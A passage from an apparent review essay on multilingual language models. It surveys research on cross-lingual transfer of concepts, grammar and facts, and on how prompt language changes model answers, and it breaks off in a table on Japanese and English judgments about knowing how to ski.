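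Models trained with real Spanish predicted English about 2% better, measured by perplexity, than models trained with shuffled Spanish, and this difference was larger than the variation between seeds. Shuffling destroys grammar and the links between neighbouring words but leaves the vocabulary intact, which suggests that the models gained a little from the way Spanish words combine. That gain could come from grammar as easily as from meaning.

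Binyamin and Sulem (2026), in *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios*, seem to offer a more positive result. They trained small encoders on 2.5 million tokens of Wikipedia, either all English or half English and half French, again with three seeds. After further training on English examples, the models had to judge whether one English sentence follows from another. The bilingual model had seen only half as much English in pretraining but was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the English-only model, a statistically significant difference.

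But a third model, pretrained only on French, scored 65.1% on the same English test. It had seen no English before the final stage, so better English concepts can't explain its score and aren't needed to explain the bilingual model's advantage. That advantage also disappeared with RoBERTa, another encoder design, where the English-only model scored 66.8% and the bilingual one 65.7%. On a standard English reading test, the original bilingual model scored only 34.7, against 45.6 for the English-only model.

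Salhan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a second language can affect what a model outputs in the first, since the losses they report are calculated directly from the model's predictions. But the lasting effect was small. In models trained on 100 million tokens, the best bilingual schedule scored 85.1 on a test of first-language grammar, compared with 86.0 for models trained only on that language. A quarter of the bilingual models' training text was English, so having less text in the first language could explain the gap.

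### How one language could reach the concepts of another

If a second language does change English concepts, one likely way is through tokens that the two languages share. For example, Dutch *brand* means "fire", but a model trained on both languages normally uses the same token embedding for it as for English "brand". Training on Dutch sentences that contain *brand* therefore also changes the embedding the model starts from when it processes the English word.

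Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, tested this with four Dutch–English models, each trained on 300 million tokens of Dutch and 100 million of English. They gave some words a single embedding for both languages and others a separate one for each. In these models, sharing an embedding affected how similar a word's hidden states were in Dutch and English sentences more than sharing a meaning did. The hidden states were similar for words with a single embedding, even when the meanings were unrelated, as with *brand*, and remained different for words with separate embeddings, even those with the same meaning in both languages, such as *winter*.

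In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found that any overlap in vocabulary helped bilingual models place related words from the two languages near each other. This grouping was much weaker in models with completely separate vocabularies. Models with overlap also did better on tests of inference and question answering across languages. A few shared words may be enough to align the two vocabularies, after which other words can also influence one another.

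Shared spelling can't fully explain the results of Mukherjee and colleagues. The excess was also positive for Chinese, Persian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian, which share few word pieces with English, and it showed no clear relation to script or language family. This is consistent with a disturbance that any added text would cause, but also with the second language affecting the first through meaning, independently of spelling.

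Bilingual documents are another possible route. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed these documents, which made up less than 2% of the text, and trained models from scratch. The models were much worse at translation because they no longer matched individual words well across languages, although they still matched whole sentences. Most other tasks across languages were largely unaffected. Mukherjee and colleagues used text with far fewer bilingual documents. Fewer than one in a thousand of its non-English documents contained a substantial amount of English. Their models may therefore have linked English words only weakly to their translations, and a model trained on ordinary web text might transfer more from one language to the other.

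Each language's share of the training data probably matters as well. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained models on English and one of 15 other languages, and tested their grammatical judgments after showing them a translation of the test sentence. Each language influenced the other, but the influence on the dominant language was much weaker. The study tested grammar, so its results are only an analogy for concepts. If the analogy holds, English concepts should change less in a typical large model, where English is dominant, than in models trained equally on two languages.

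### The same space with a different arrangement

A bilingual model's English concepts can differ from those of an English-only model even if both of its languages share one concept space, because training on two languages can arrange that space differently than training on English alone would. Activation patching would still work in such a model, because it tests whether the two languages use the same representation of a concept, not where that representation lies relative to others.

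*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also found that models formed a shared space whatever the share of English in their training text. The study measured how evenly each feature responds to five languages, but two models could both have highly multilingual features and still differ in which concepts are close together. In the model trained on equal shares of all five languages, some features linked the Arabic word *qalb* ("heart") to its older sense of "change", which suggests that relations from a single language can enter the shared space. The study did not test whether "heart" had also moved closer to "change" in English.

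In that study's 12-layer model without English, features were most multilingual in the fifth and sixth layers. In the models of Mukherjee and colleagues, which also have 12 layers, English concepts changed most in the middle layers. A second language may therefore affect English most in the layers where the two languages have the most in common, which would make sense if each concept there has to serve both. But adding code to the training data might also have its largest effect in those layers.

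The direction of the changes could show whether Chinese meanings cause them. If they do, English concepts in the Chinese–English model should move towards the positions their translations have in a model trained only on Chinese. Mukherjee and colleagues could make this comparison because they already have Chinese-only models, which they used to study how English affects Chinese concepts. Two Chinese–English models with different seeds should also shift English concepts in similar ways, and in different ways from two French–English models.

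## Do shared representations do the same work in every language?

A model can represent two languages in the same way but use those representations differently in each. Suppose that, apart from a marker for the language, a model represents "the men" and French *les hommes* as (1, 1), and "the man" and *l'homme* as (−1, −1). Any measure of similarity would give the two languages a perfect score. But in the later layers, the English verb might depend on the first number and the French verb on the second. Changing the first number for "the men" to −1 would then turn "are" into "is", while the same change for *les hommes* would not affect *sont*. To find such a difference, researchers have to change the hidden states and see how the output changes.

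### Swapping features between languages

A single number in a hidden state usually contributes to many properties, which makes hidden states hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, each scaled by its strength. Training adjusts the dictionary until the sums come close to the original hidden states.

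Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, used this tool to test whether languages can exchange features while a model solves school mathematics. Five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters attempted 250 word problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, with instructions to reason in the language of the problem. The researchers kept only the problems that a model solved in all six languages. The test then works as follows:

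1. Take the model's hidden states for the same problem in two languages, such as German and Chinese, at the same layer and the same distance from the end of the reasoning.
2. Describe each with a sparse autoencoder, which allows 128 active features at a time, and find the features that are active in both.
3. In the German hidden state, give these shared features the values they have in the Chinese one.
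4. Run the remaining layers and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change at the end of the German reasoning.

If $h$ is the German hidden state, $f$ its feature values and $f'$ the values after the swap, the new hidden state is

$$h'=\mathrm{decode}(f')+\big(h-\mathrm{decode}(f)\big)$$

The term in brackets restores whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, so only the shared features change. If these features have the same function in both languages, replacing their German values with the Chinese ones should barely change the probabilities.

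The ranges in this table cover all the layers tested in each model. Disruption is how much the probabilities change per swapped feature, measured by KL divergence (0 means no change) and given in thousandths.

| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Active features in common | Disruption per swapped feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 87–96% | 8.5–25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 11–62% | 8.1–46.3 |
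| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 13–51% | 5.0–17.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 1–17% | 2.9–10.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 4–6% | 3.9–18.2 |

Models of similar size differ widely in the share of features their languages have in common. In the two Qwen models, this share rises with depth, from 11–15% in the earlier layers tested to 50–62% in the last. But the overlap does not predict how much swapping a feature disrupts a model. Languages in Gemma share nearly 20 times as many features as languages in Llama, yet the disruption is about equal.

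Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second autoencoder for each layer, with an extra reward for describing the same problem with similar features in every language. This raised geometric similarity, which compares the pattern of distances among problems in one language with the pattern in another, in nearly all of the 78 layers, but it made the features more interchangeable in only 39. Those 39 included all 25 Qwen layers and none of the 16 Gemma layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its features became more interchangeable in only 7 of 17 layers. Only the autoencoders changed, while the models stayed the same. The extra reward may have favoured features that identify a problem, whether or not the model uses them to solve it.

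Much of Gemma's overlap of about 90% probably comes from features that are active whatever the problem. In the layer where the researchers checked, shared features taken from a different problem disturbed Gemma slightly less than features from the same problem in another language. In Qwen and Llama, features from a different problem disturbed the model more, so at least some of what their languages share concerns the problem itself. Across the models, the most consistently shared features respond to the full stop after an answer, to words that introduce a result, such as German *ist*, and to the start of a reasoning step. These features are good evidence that models represent the layout of a solution similarly across languages, but weak evidence that they do the arithmetic similarly.

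The low figures for Llama and Phi are uncertain because these models solved few problems in all six languages, which left little data for training their autoencoders. Llama's had about 46,000 hidden states per layer, compared with 390,000 for Qwen3-4B. The study also has no baseline comparable to seed variation. It used one solution per problem in each language, but swapping features between two English solutions to the same problem would show how much disruption comes from wording alone. Finally, the study excluded problems that a model could solve in English but not in Russian, which may have removed the cases in which the two languages share least.

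### A direction for plurals

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided sparse autoencoders, because these can find interpretable features even in untrained networks and tend to find different ones each time. They searched instead for a single direction that controls one point of grammar. After "The man near the cabinet", a model should continue with "is", and after "The men near the cabinet" with "are". If $h$ is the hidden state from the first sentence, $s$ the one from the second and $a$ a direction of length 1, the intervention is

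$$h'=h+\big(\langle s,a\rangle-\langle h,a\rangle\big)\,a$$

This moves the first sentence to the second one's position along $a$ and changes nothing else. The researchers trained $a$ on English pairs until the move turned "is" into "are". They then used the same $a$ on Italian pairs such as *l'uomo* and *gli uomini* to see whether it turned *è* into *sono*. Because no English values enter the Italian sentence, this tests whether both languages encode grammatical number along the same direction.

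They did this for number agreement in 12 languages, for the choice between "he" and "she" in 13, and for question structure ("I know that she saw the…" against "I know what she saw.") in 7, covering 15 different languages in all. The four models had between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters. In every model and construction, directions from one language worked significantly better in other languages than in two controls. One control paired the sentences with unrelated words such as "dog" and "give", and the other applied a direction to a different construction. Directions for number also worked on verbs that had not appeared in training, such as "has" and "have". For question structure, the advantage over unrelated words was mostly not significant with new words, so that result is less secure.

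Transfer was weaker between languages with less similar grammars. Boguraev and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts how well a direction works from the typological distance between the languages, allowing for differences between models and between individual languages. Their score rises as the intervention makes the new form more likely and the old one less likely. For number agreement, measured at the first noun, the score fell by 0.58 on average for each standard deviation of distance. Across the nine combinations of construction and sentence position, the drop ranged from 0.32 to 1.04, and all nine were significant.

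The researchers expected smaller models to share more, since they have less room for duplicates, but size alone had no significant effect. At three of the nine positions, distance had a somewhat larger effect in larger models. The difference was largest for gender agreement, where the drop per standard deviation of distance was 0.32 in a model of average size and 0.48 in a model one standard deviation larger. With only four models, this is a weak trend.

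Typological distance may not be the cause either. Languages with similar grammars also tend to share words and word pieces, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. Shared spelling can't fully explain the transfer, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts. In mGPT, the one model with public training data, transfer was strongest both to and from languages that resembled many others. The amount of training text predicted transfer less consistently.

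### Language and content in separate layers

Shared content is useful only if a model can also express it in the right language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, mapped the layers at which the content and the output language become available. They looked for passages that a model translates well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to English. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time, and then repeated this with a hidden state from a different passage. If the state from the different passage works equally well, the copied states can't be supplying the content of the passage.

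| First layer at which copying has the effect | Gemma-3-4B (34 layers) | Qwen3.5-9B (32 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model switches to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| The content carries over | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| The model switches to a specific other language | 24 | 28 | 24 |

At layer 16, Gemma switched to English just as readily whether the hidden state came from the right passage or a wrong one. Adding the average difference between successful and failing prompts also caused the switch, so it behaves like a single direction shared by all passages. This supports the idea that English can dominate a model's output words without rearranging its concepts. At layer 17, the hidden state began to help if it came from the right passage and do harm if it came from a wrong one.

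The same jump appeared in reading comprehension, on questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language but not in another. Copying the hidden state from the successful version into the failed one gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying a hidden state from a different question gave about 26%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options. The jump may not show that content works the same way across languages, because the answer was always a letter from A to D, and by layer 17 the hidden state may have contained little more than the chosen letter.

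Switching between closely related languages was much harder. Copying switched 68–94% of outputs when the successful translations were into English, but at most 12% between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian.

Sparse autoencoder features were a misleading guide to what controls Gemma's output language. Where changing whole hidden states switched Gemma to English in 76–97% of cases, changing only the features that respond to the languages involved had no effect. Other features clearly distinguished Nynorsk from Swedish, but changing them had no effect either. Qian and Scherrer intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so the choice between related languages may depend on information at other positions.

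### Facts learned in only one language

Separation between languages lowers capability most plainly when a model knows a fact in one language but can't use it in another. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They wrote 384 questions about Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11. One question asks who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer, Tobias Meister, has an article only in German, so a model that answers correctly in Hindi probably learned it from German text.

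Gemini 2.0 Pro did best overall of the eight models tested, answering correctly in both the original language and the other one in 41.6% of cases. It gave correct answers in another language for 65.0% of the facts it got right in the original. The figure was 67.0% for GPT-4o and between 17% and 40% for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models kept learning more facts, but the share they could also recall in another language rose by only about 7 percentage points from the 14-billion-parameter model to the largest.

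These figures may be too high, since a fact without a Hindi Wikipedia article can still appear elsewhere in Hindi text. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* by controlling the training text. They trained a small English model further on Persian, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. Most of the facts the model knew in English did not carry over, and facts about Persian subjects, which are rare in English text, hardly carried over at all. Deleting only the sentences that stated a fact was not enough, because the remaining text still contained clues. Easy multiple-choice options also made transfer look much better than it was, since a model can guess that someone with a Persian name was born in Iran.

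The problem is recall more than understanding. When Goldman and colleagues included the relevant passage in the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash's transfer score rose from 62.3% to 96.0%. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with newer models. Each model received two documents on the same subject, the first in English and the second in a language such as Korean, and only the second contained the answer. Five commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, answered questions in either language about equally well. But three open models with 8 billion parameters scored 12 to 18 points lower when the question was in English.

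Some of the missing facts are in the model but hard to retrieve. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on *ECLeKTic* tests, recall across languages rose by 15 points when a model considered where a fact comes from and then reasoned in a language of its choice, compared with 6 points when it reasoned in the language of the question. Changing the language could not have helped much if the model lacked the facts.

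### A barrier between scripts

The writing system seems to matter more than the language. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) tested open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on *ECLeKTic* for three of them. These percentages can't be compared with the 2025 scores, which count only facts the model also knew in the original language.

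| Model | All questions | Same script as the fact's language | Different script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3 | 32.8 | 26.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25.5 | 29.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.6 | 24.6 | 18.5 |

When the fact and the question were in the same script, this added about 12 points, after accounting for the model, the fact's language and how well the model reads the question's language. It added 13 on a second set of questions about local knowledge. Once the analysis included script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or even whether they were the same language.

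Names are part of the reason. These models reason almost entirely in English, so for a Hindi question about a Korean singer they have to recognise the name in Hindi script and connect it with what they learned from Korean text. When Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the name as written in the original language, accuracy rose by 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the rest, which closed only part of the gap.

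Gaber and colleagues provide experimental evidence that links between words help a model use facts across languages. In their small English–Arabic model, a text stating an invented fact was worth only 0.9% as much when it was not in the language of the question, averaged over both directions. When they replaced each Arabic word in the training text with an English equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar, the average rose to 12.6% (17.9% from Arabic to English and 7.3% from English to Arabic). For Russian, it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters had no such effect, and matching them with random English words raised the average only to 3.0%. Facts therefore transfer better when words with the same meaning share a token, but a shared alphabet alone does little between unrelated languages.

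The change also made the Arabic–English model about 4% better at predicting English (measured by perplexity), although it had seen fewer Arabic documents. This suggests that keeping the languages apart had made the model worse at English too. But even with shared tokens, the model lost most of the value of a fact stated in the other language.

These low rates are compatible with the much higher scores on *ECLeKTic*. At the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of 5.9%, a thousand German texts about a voice actor would be worth about 59 English ones, which could be enough for the model to answer a question about the actor. A fact that appears in only a few German texts would not carry over to English. None of the recall tests included the strongest current models, which may have narrowed the gap.

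### Shared by degrees

In these results, languages share representations to different degrees. The concept of a mill carries over between languages almost completely, a direction for plurals carries over less well the more two grammars differ, and a new fact about a bicycle company hardly carries over at all. An accurate description therefore has to specify what is shared, between which languages and for what use. A single percentage for a whole model, such as Gemma's 90%, is misleading.

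The degree of sharing does not always vary smoothly. A transfer score of 65% is an average over facts that transferred and facts that did not. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, sharing between the two copies of English rose abruptly once their token embeddings had enough in common.

A model can also use the same mechanism for several languages but draw different distinctions with it in each. Boguraev and colleagues point out that Arabic has a singular and a plural, like English, but also a dual for pairs of things. A model could represent number along one direction in both languages and distinguish a third value only in Arabic. Similarly, it could use one direction from light blue to dark blue for every language, but place a boundary between the two only in Russian.

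## Does the language of a question change what a model answers?

A model may answer the same question differently in Russian and in English for at least two reasons. It may have learned different opinions and customs from the texts in each language, such as what to bring to a dinner party. Or the words in the two languages may group things differently. For example, a model might say in English that navy and sky blue are the same basic colour, and in Russian that they are two. This would be a case of semantic structure affecting an answer, because the difference comes from what the words mean. Most of the differences researchers have found look more like the first kind, or could be either.

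### Questionnaires in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE questionnaires from cultural psychology in English and Chinese. Some measured social orientation, meaning whether someone puts their own goals first (independent) or gives more weight to relationships and shared norms (interdependent). Others measured whether someone's cognitive style is analytic or holistic. When a colleague makes a mistake, an analytic thinker tends to blame the colleague, while a holistic thinker also considers the workload or unclear instructions.

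According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), two models completed each measure 100 times per language. Both gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English, the same way Chinese people tend to differ from Americans. In Chinese, the models were also more likely to recommend an insurance slogan about "your family's future" over one about "your future".

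The researchers then told the models, in English, to answer as a Chinese person, and the English answers became more like the Chinese ones. So the models didn't need Chinese words or grammar to give such answers. They seem to have learned what Chinese people tend to say, and asking in Chinese may be just one way to prompt those answers.

Sun and Wang dispute the study in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025). Asking a question 100 times reduces random variation in the answers, but it doesn't remove the effect of a particular translation. However, Lu and colleagues report the same pattern across different measures and prompt formats, so a single odd translation is an unlikely explanation.

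Writing a prompt in Chinese can also have a different effect from describing a Chinese setting. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o assessed a friend who might be depressed. The researchers separately varied the language of the key message and whether the friend was a Chinese speaker in China or an English speaker in the United States.

| ChatGPT-4o's rating | Message in English | Message in Chinese | Friend in the US | Friend in China |
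|---|---|---|---|---|
| How depressed the friend is | 68.2 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| How strongly it would recommend a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Language has a large effect on the recommendation, accounting for about a third of the variation once the other factors are set aside (partial eta squared = 0.35). Using Chinese lowered the depression rating, while placing the friend in China raised it, so the model wasn't just treating Chinese as a sign that the friend lived in China. It may have learned that Chinese texts suggest therapy less often, which would again be a difference in custom, not in what "depression" means.

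### Eleven models in sixteen languages

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, ran a much larger comparison, with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics such as immigration, democracy and public transport. For each combination, the method was as follows:

1. The model writes ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that are meant to be neutral, all from prompts in the same language.
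2. Other models turn each passage into a list of numbers.
3. A simple classifier learns to tell the passages in favour from those against.
4. The classifier scores the neutral passages. Their average is the *neutral point*, which is higher when the neutral passages resemble the case in favour.

Amayuelas and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in these scores goes with each factor.

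| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of systematic variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything that involves the choice of model | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences among the ten prompts | 88.0% | Not included |

Language explains about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model does, but systematic variation is only 12% of the total. Rewording a request within one language usually changed the result more than switching to another language. Regenerating the neutral passages without randomness barely changed this, so the cause is the prompts, not random word choice.

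No language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic. The widest gap between languages was on democracy, where the neutral point was highest in Arabic and lowest in Japanese. On public transport, all 11 models had a higher neutral point in Chinese than in Portuguese, but on most other topics this gap narrowed or reversed.

The neutral point is relative to the arguments that the same model wrote in the same language. If a model's Japanese case for democracy were unusually enthusiastic, a balanced article would look closer to the case against. The results therefore don't establish that models are more sceptical of democracy in Japanese.

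Translation is another possible cause. Claude Opus 4.7 translated all the prompts once, so all 11 models saw the same translations. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61, but shared oddities in the translations could account for some of that agreement. To estimate how much wording matters, Amayuelas and colleagues swapped synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding". This moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. For wording to explain the whole language effect, a new translation would have to move the neutral point about 1.7 times as far as a synonym swap does. That seems possible for some languages, especially Swahili, which had the most suspect translations.

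The pattern doesn't obviously follow culture either. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the neutral points on 11 topics with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, and found no significant correlation. With only 16 languages, they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The pairs of languages with the most similar profiles included Spanish and Russian, Hindi and Swahili, and Greek and Chinese. If inherited vocabulary or grammar were the main cause, Spanish should have resembled Portuguese more than Russian. But these pairs change with the choice of topics, so they are weak evidence.

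### What Claude's users get

Real conversations avoid the problem of translated prompts. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) analysed 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a job offer. The conversations were spread evenly over 20 languages and three versions of Claude. Claude itself labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

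Claude's answers varied most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. They were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was also most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic points out that someone who asks for feedback on a business plan in Hindi may get a different impression of its quality from someone who asks in Russian.

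The four scales capture only 15% of the variation in values across responses. The Decoder notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, was also one of the models studied, and that Anthropic could not fully rule out bias in how the model labels different languages. If it calls a polite Hindi sentence "warm" more readily than an equivalent sentence in another language, some of the measured difference between languages would come from the labeling. The adjustments may also miss differences between users. People may write more formally or more playfully in one language than in another, and Claude may match their tone.

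Anthropic doesn't know the cause. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data, and that some languages may have a larger share of professional writing. Neither explanation involves a difference in how the model arranges concepts. A model could judge the business plan identically in Hindi and Russian but have learned to give criticism more gently in one of them.

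### Questions with the same answer everywhere

Other comparisons have found very little variation. For *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, an article in the magazine The Argument, Piper (2025) wrote 15 questions based on the World Values Survey and paid human translators to translate them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 answered each question three times per language, including English.

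On most questions, the answers were very similar across languages and broadly liberal. In every language, the models rejected the idea that a son's education matters more than a daughter's, although many people around the world accept it. They also told a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault. DeepSeek was an exception when a user wanted to reassure a sister who was worried about a protest. It helped, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT did not, which suggests that the difference came from DeepSeek's training rather than the Chinese language.

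Piper also shows that a chance difference between languages can easily look cultural. When asked which qualities children should learn, ChatGPT chose good manners and hard work in Chinese, and tolerance in English. The Chinese answer fits a common idea of Chinese values, but DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first when asked in Chinese.

Piper concludes that the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis is probably false for AI. The answers are good evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis that Piper describes, but they are weaker evidence about the weak form. A model can agree in every language that daughters deserve an education and still stress different arguments depending on the language when it writes an article about gender policy. Amayuelas and colleagues measured this kind of difference.

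Models may also have given similar answers across languages because they worked them out in the same language. In a chat window, Piper saw Claude reason in English before replying in the language of the question. If that is common, similar answers show only that translating an English answer preserves it. Amayuelas and colleagues turned reasoning off, which may be one reason they found more variation. But written reasoning in English can't fully explain the similarity, because GPT-4o also gave similar answers and it doesn't write out its reasoning first.

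Another argument for uniformity is that models only express Western ideas in local terms. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash for metaphors for time, death, success, family and freedom. The prompts named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country, and everything was in English. For each concept, the researchers tested whether the metaphors written without a country were closer to the American ones than to those for each of the other four countries. The American metaphors were significantly closer in 6 of the 20 comparisons and significantly farther away in 2, with no clear difference in the other 12.

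That is a modest American lean, which is unsurprising for prompts in English. The metaphors themselves look local rather than Western. For death in India, 17 of 20 described a clay pot that breaks and lets the air inside rejoin the sky, an image from Hindu philosophy. For China, most described a fallen leaf returning to its roots. The model had learned a well-known image for each country and repeated it. It could reproduce a culture's customs without using its language, as in the English answers that Lu and colleagues obtained from a "Chinese person". The study therefore doesn't show whether prompt language affects answers, but it does show that answers can differ when the language stays the same.

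### Does grammar affect reasoning about causes?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow of Babel*, tried to trace a difference to the structure of a language. They built BICAUSE, a set of 400 short cause-and-effect chains in matching Chinese and English versions. One chain is "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. A reversed version begins with the aroma and ends with the toaster.

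The main test measured how Qwen1.5-1.8B distributes its attention over the parts of a causal chain. In Chinese, the model gave the most attention to the cause, followed by the intermediate effect and then the final effect. In English, it spread its attention more evenly and gave more to the later parts than to the cause. It also attended more to subjects in Chinese and more to verbs in English.

The researchers connect this with a well-known difference in grammar. Chinese sentences tend to begin with the topic and often leave out subjects that are clear from context, while English relies more on its verbs. They think the model has learned a cause-first pattern for Chinese and applies it too rigidly. Reversing the order lowered its accuracy from about 91% to 77% in Chinese, but only to 88.5% in English.

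Results for the other models undermine this explanation.

| Model | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.0 | 53.2 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 | 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
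| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

In Chinese, the reversed order lowered accuracy in only two of the eight models and slightly raised it in the rest. In English, it lowered accuracy in four. The larger Qwen models did not have the small Qwen model's problem with Chinese word order.

The study also can't separate the effect of grammar from that of training data. Chinese grammar allows both orders, but the researchers say that putting the effect first is rare in Chinese writing and common in English. A model would therefore see more effect-first sentences in English even if the two grammars were identical. To test this, someone could train two models on the same Chinese text, with one copy rewritten so that effects come first as often as they do in English. If the rewriting removed the difference in attention, the cause would be how often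 writers choose each order, not what the grammar requires.

When the small Qwen model solved a problem in both languages, its hidden states at the end of the chain of thought were very similar. The model may therefore reach much the same representation even when its attention differs between languages.

### English is not always the best language

A model may also answer differently because it understands one language less well. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested this with 40 short scenarios in 12 languages. In one, the model reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to answer whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted each item into their native language, and 40 native speakers per language took the same test. The table shows the estimated percentage of correct answers in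 eight of the languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, but was level with the best for Grok-3. GPT-4o did better in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text. In Japanese, the models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, although people found the Japanese questions slightly easier than the English ones.

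The amount of training text therefore can't be all that matters. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models split text into tokens suits some languages better. They also found that models did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish, and that the number of speakers mattered more for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. But they chose Spanish as the reference because models did well in it, so we should expect some advantage for similar languages. With only 12 languages, a few results can also create or erase such a pattern.

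The task depends on working out who did what to whom, including in passive sentences, and "deceive" means much the same in all the languages tested. The scores therefore have little to do with how a language arranges its concepts. The models are also old, and they had to answer in one word, with no room to reason. The results are more useful as a warning about comparing answers across languages. If a model misreads more questions in Japanese than in Spanish, its answers will differ even when its opinions and concepts are the same.

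### Knowing how to ski

In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) discuss a case where the meaning of a word does seem to determine the answer. In an earlier survey by Mizumoto, 19% of English speakers and 68% of Japanese speakers said that a person who has read textbooks and watched videos about skiing, but has never skied, knows how to ski. When a person gained the ability to sing well by artificial means, without any training, 79% of English speakers but only 17% of Japanese speakers said that the person knows how to sing well.

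A general difference in outlook probably doesn't explain this, because one group would have to be much more generous about skiing and much stricter about singing. Mizumoto and colleagues cite a linguistic analysis that fits both results, in which the Japanese expression is mainly about how one *ought* to do something and the English one is more about being able to do it. Someone who has read the textbooks knows how one ought to ski, but someone with an artificially acquired voice may have no idea how one ought to sing.

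The researchers put these cases to four chatbots in 2024, normally five times each. The table shows how often they answered yes.

| | Skiing, English | Skiing, Japanese | Singing, English | Singing, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | 19% | 68% | 79% | 17% |
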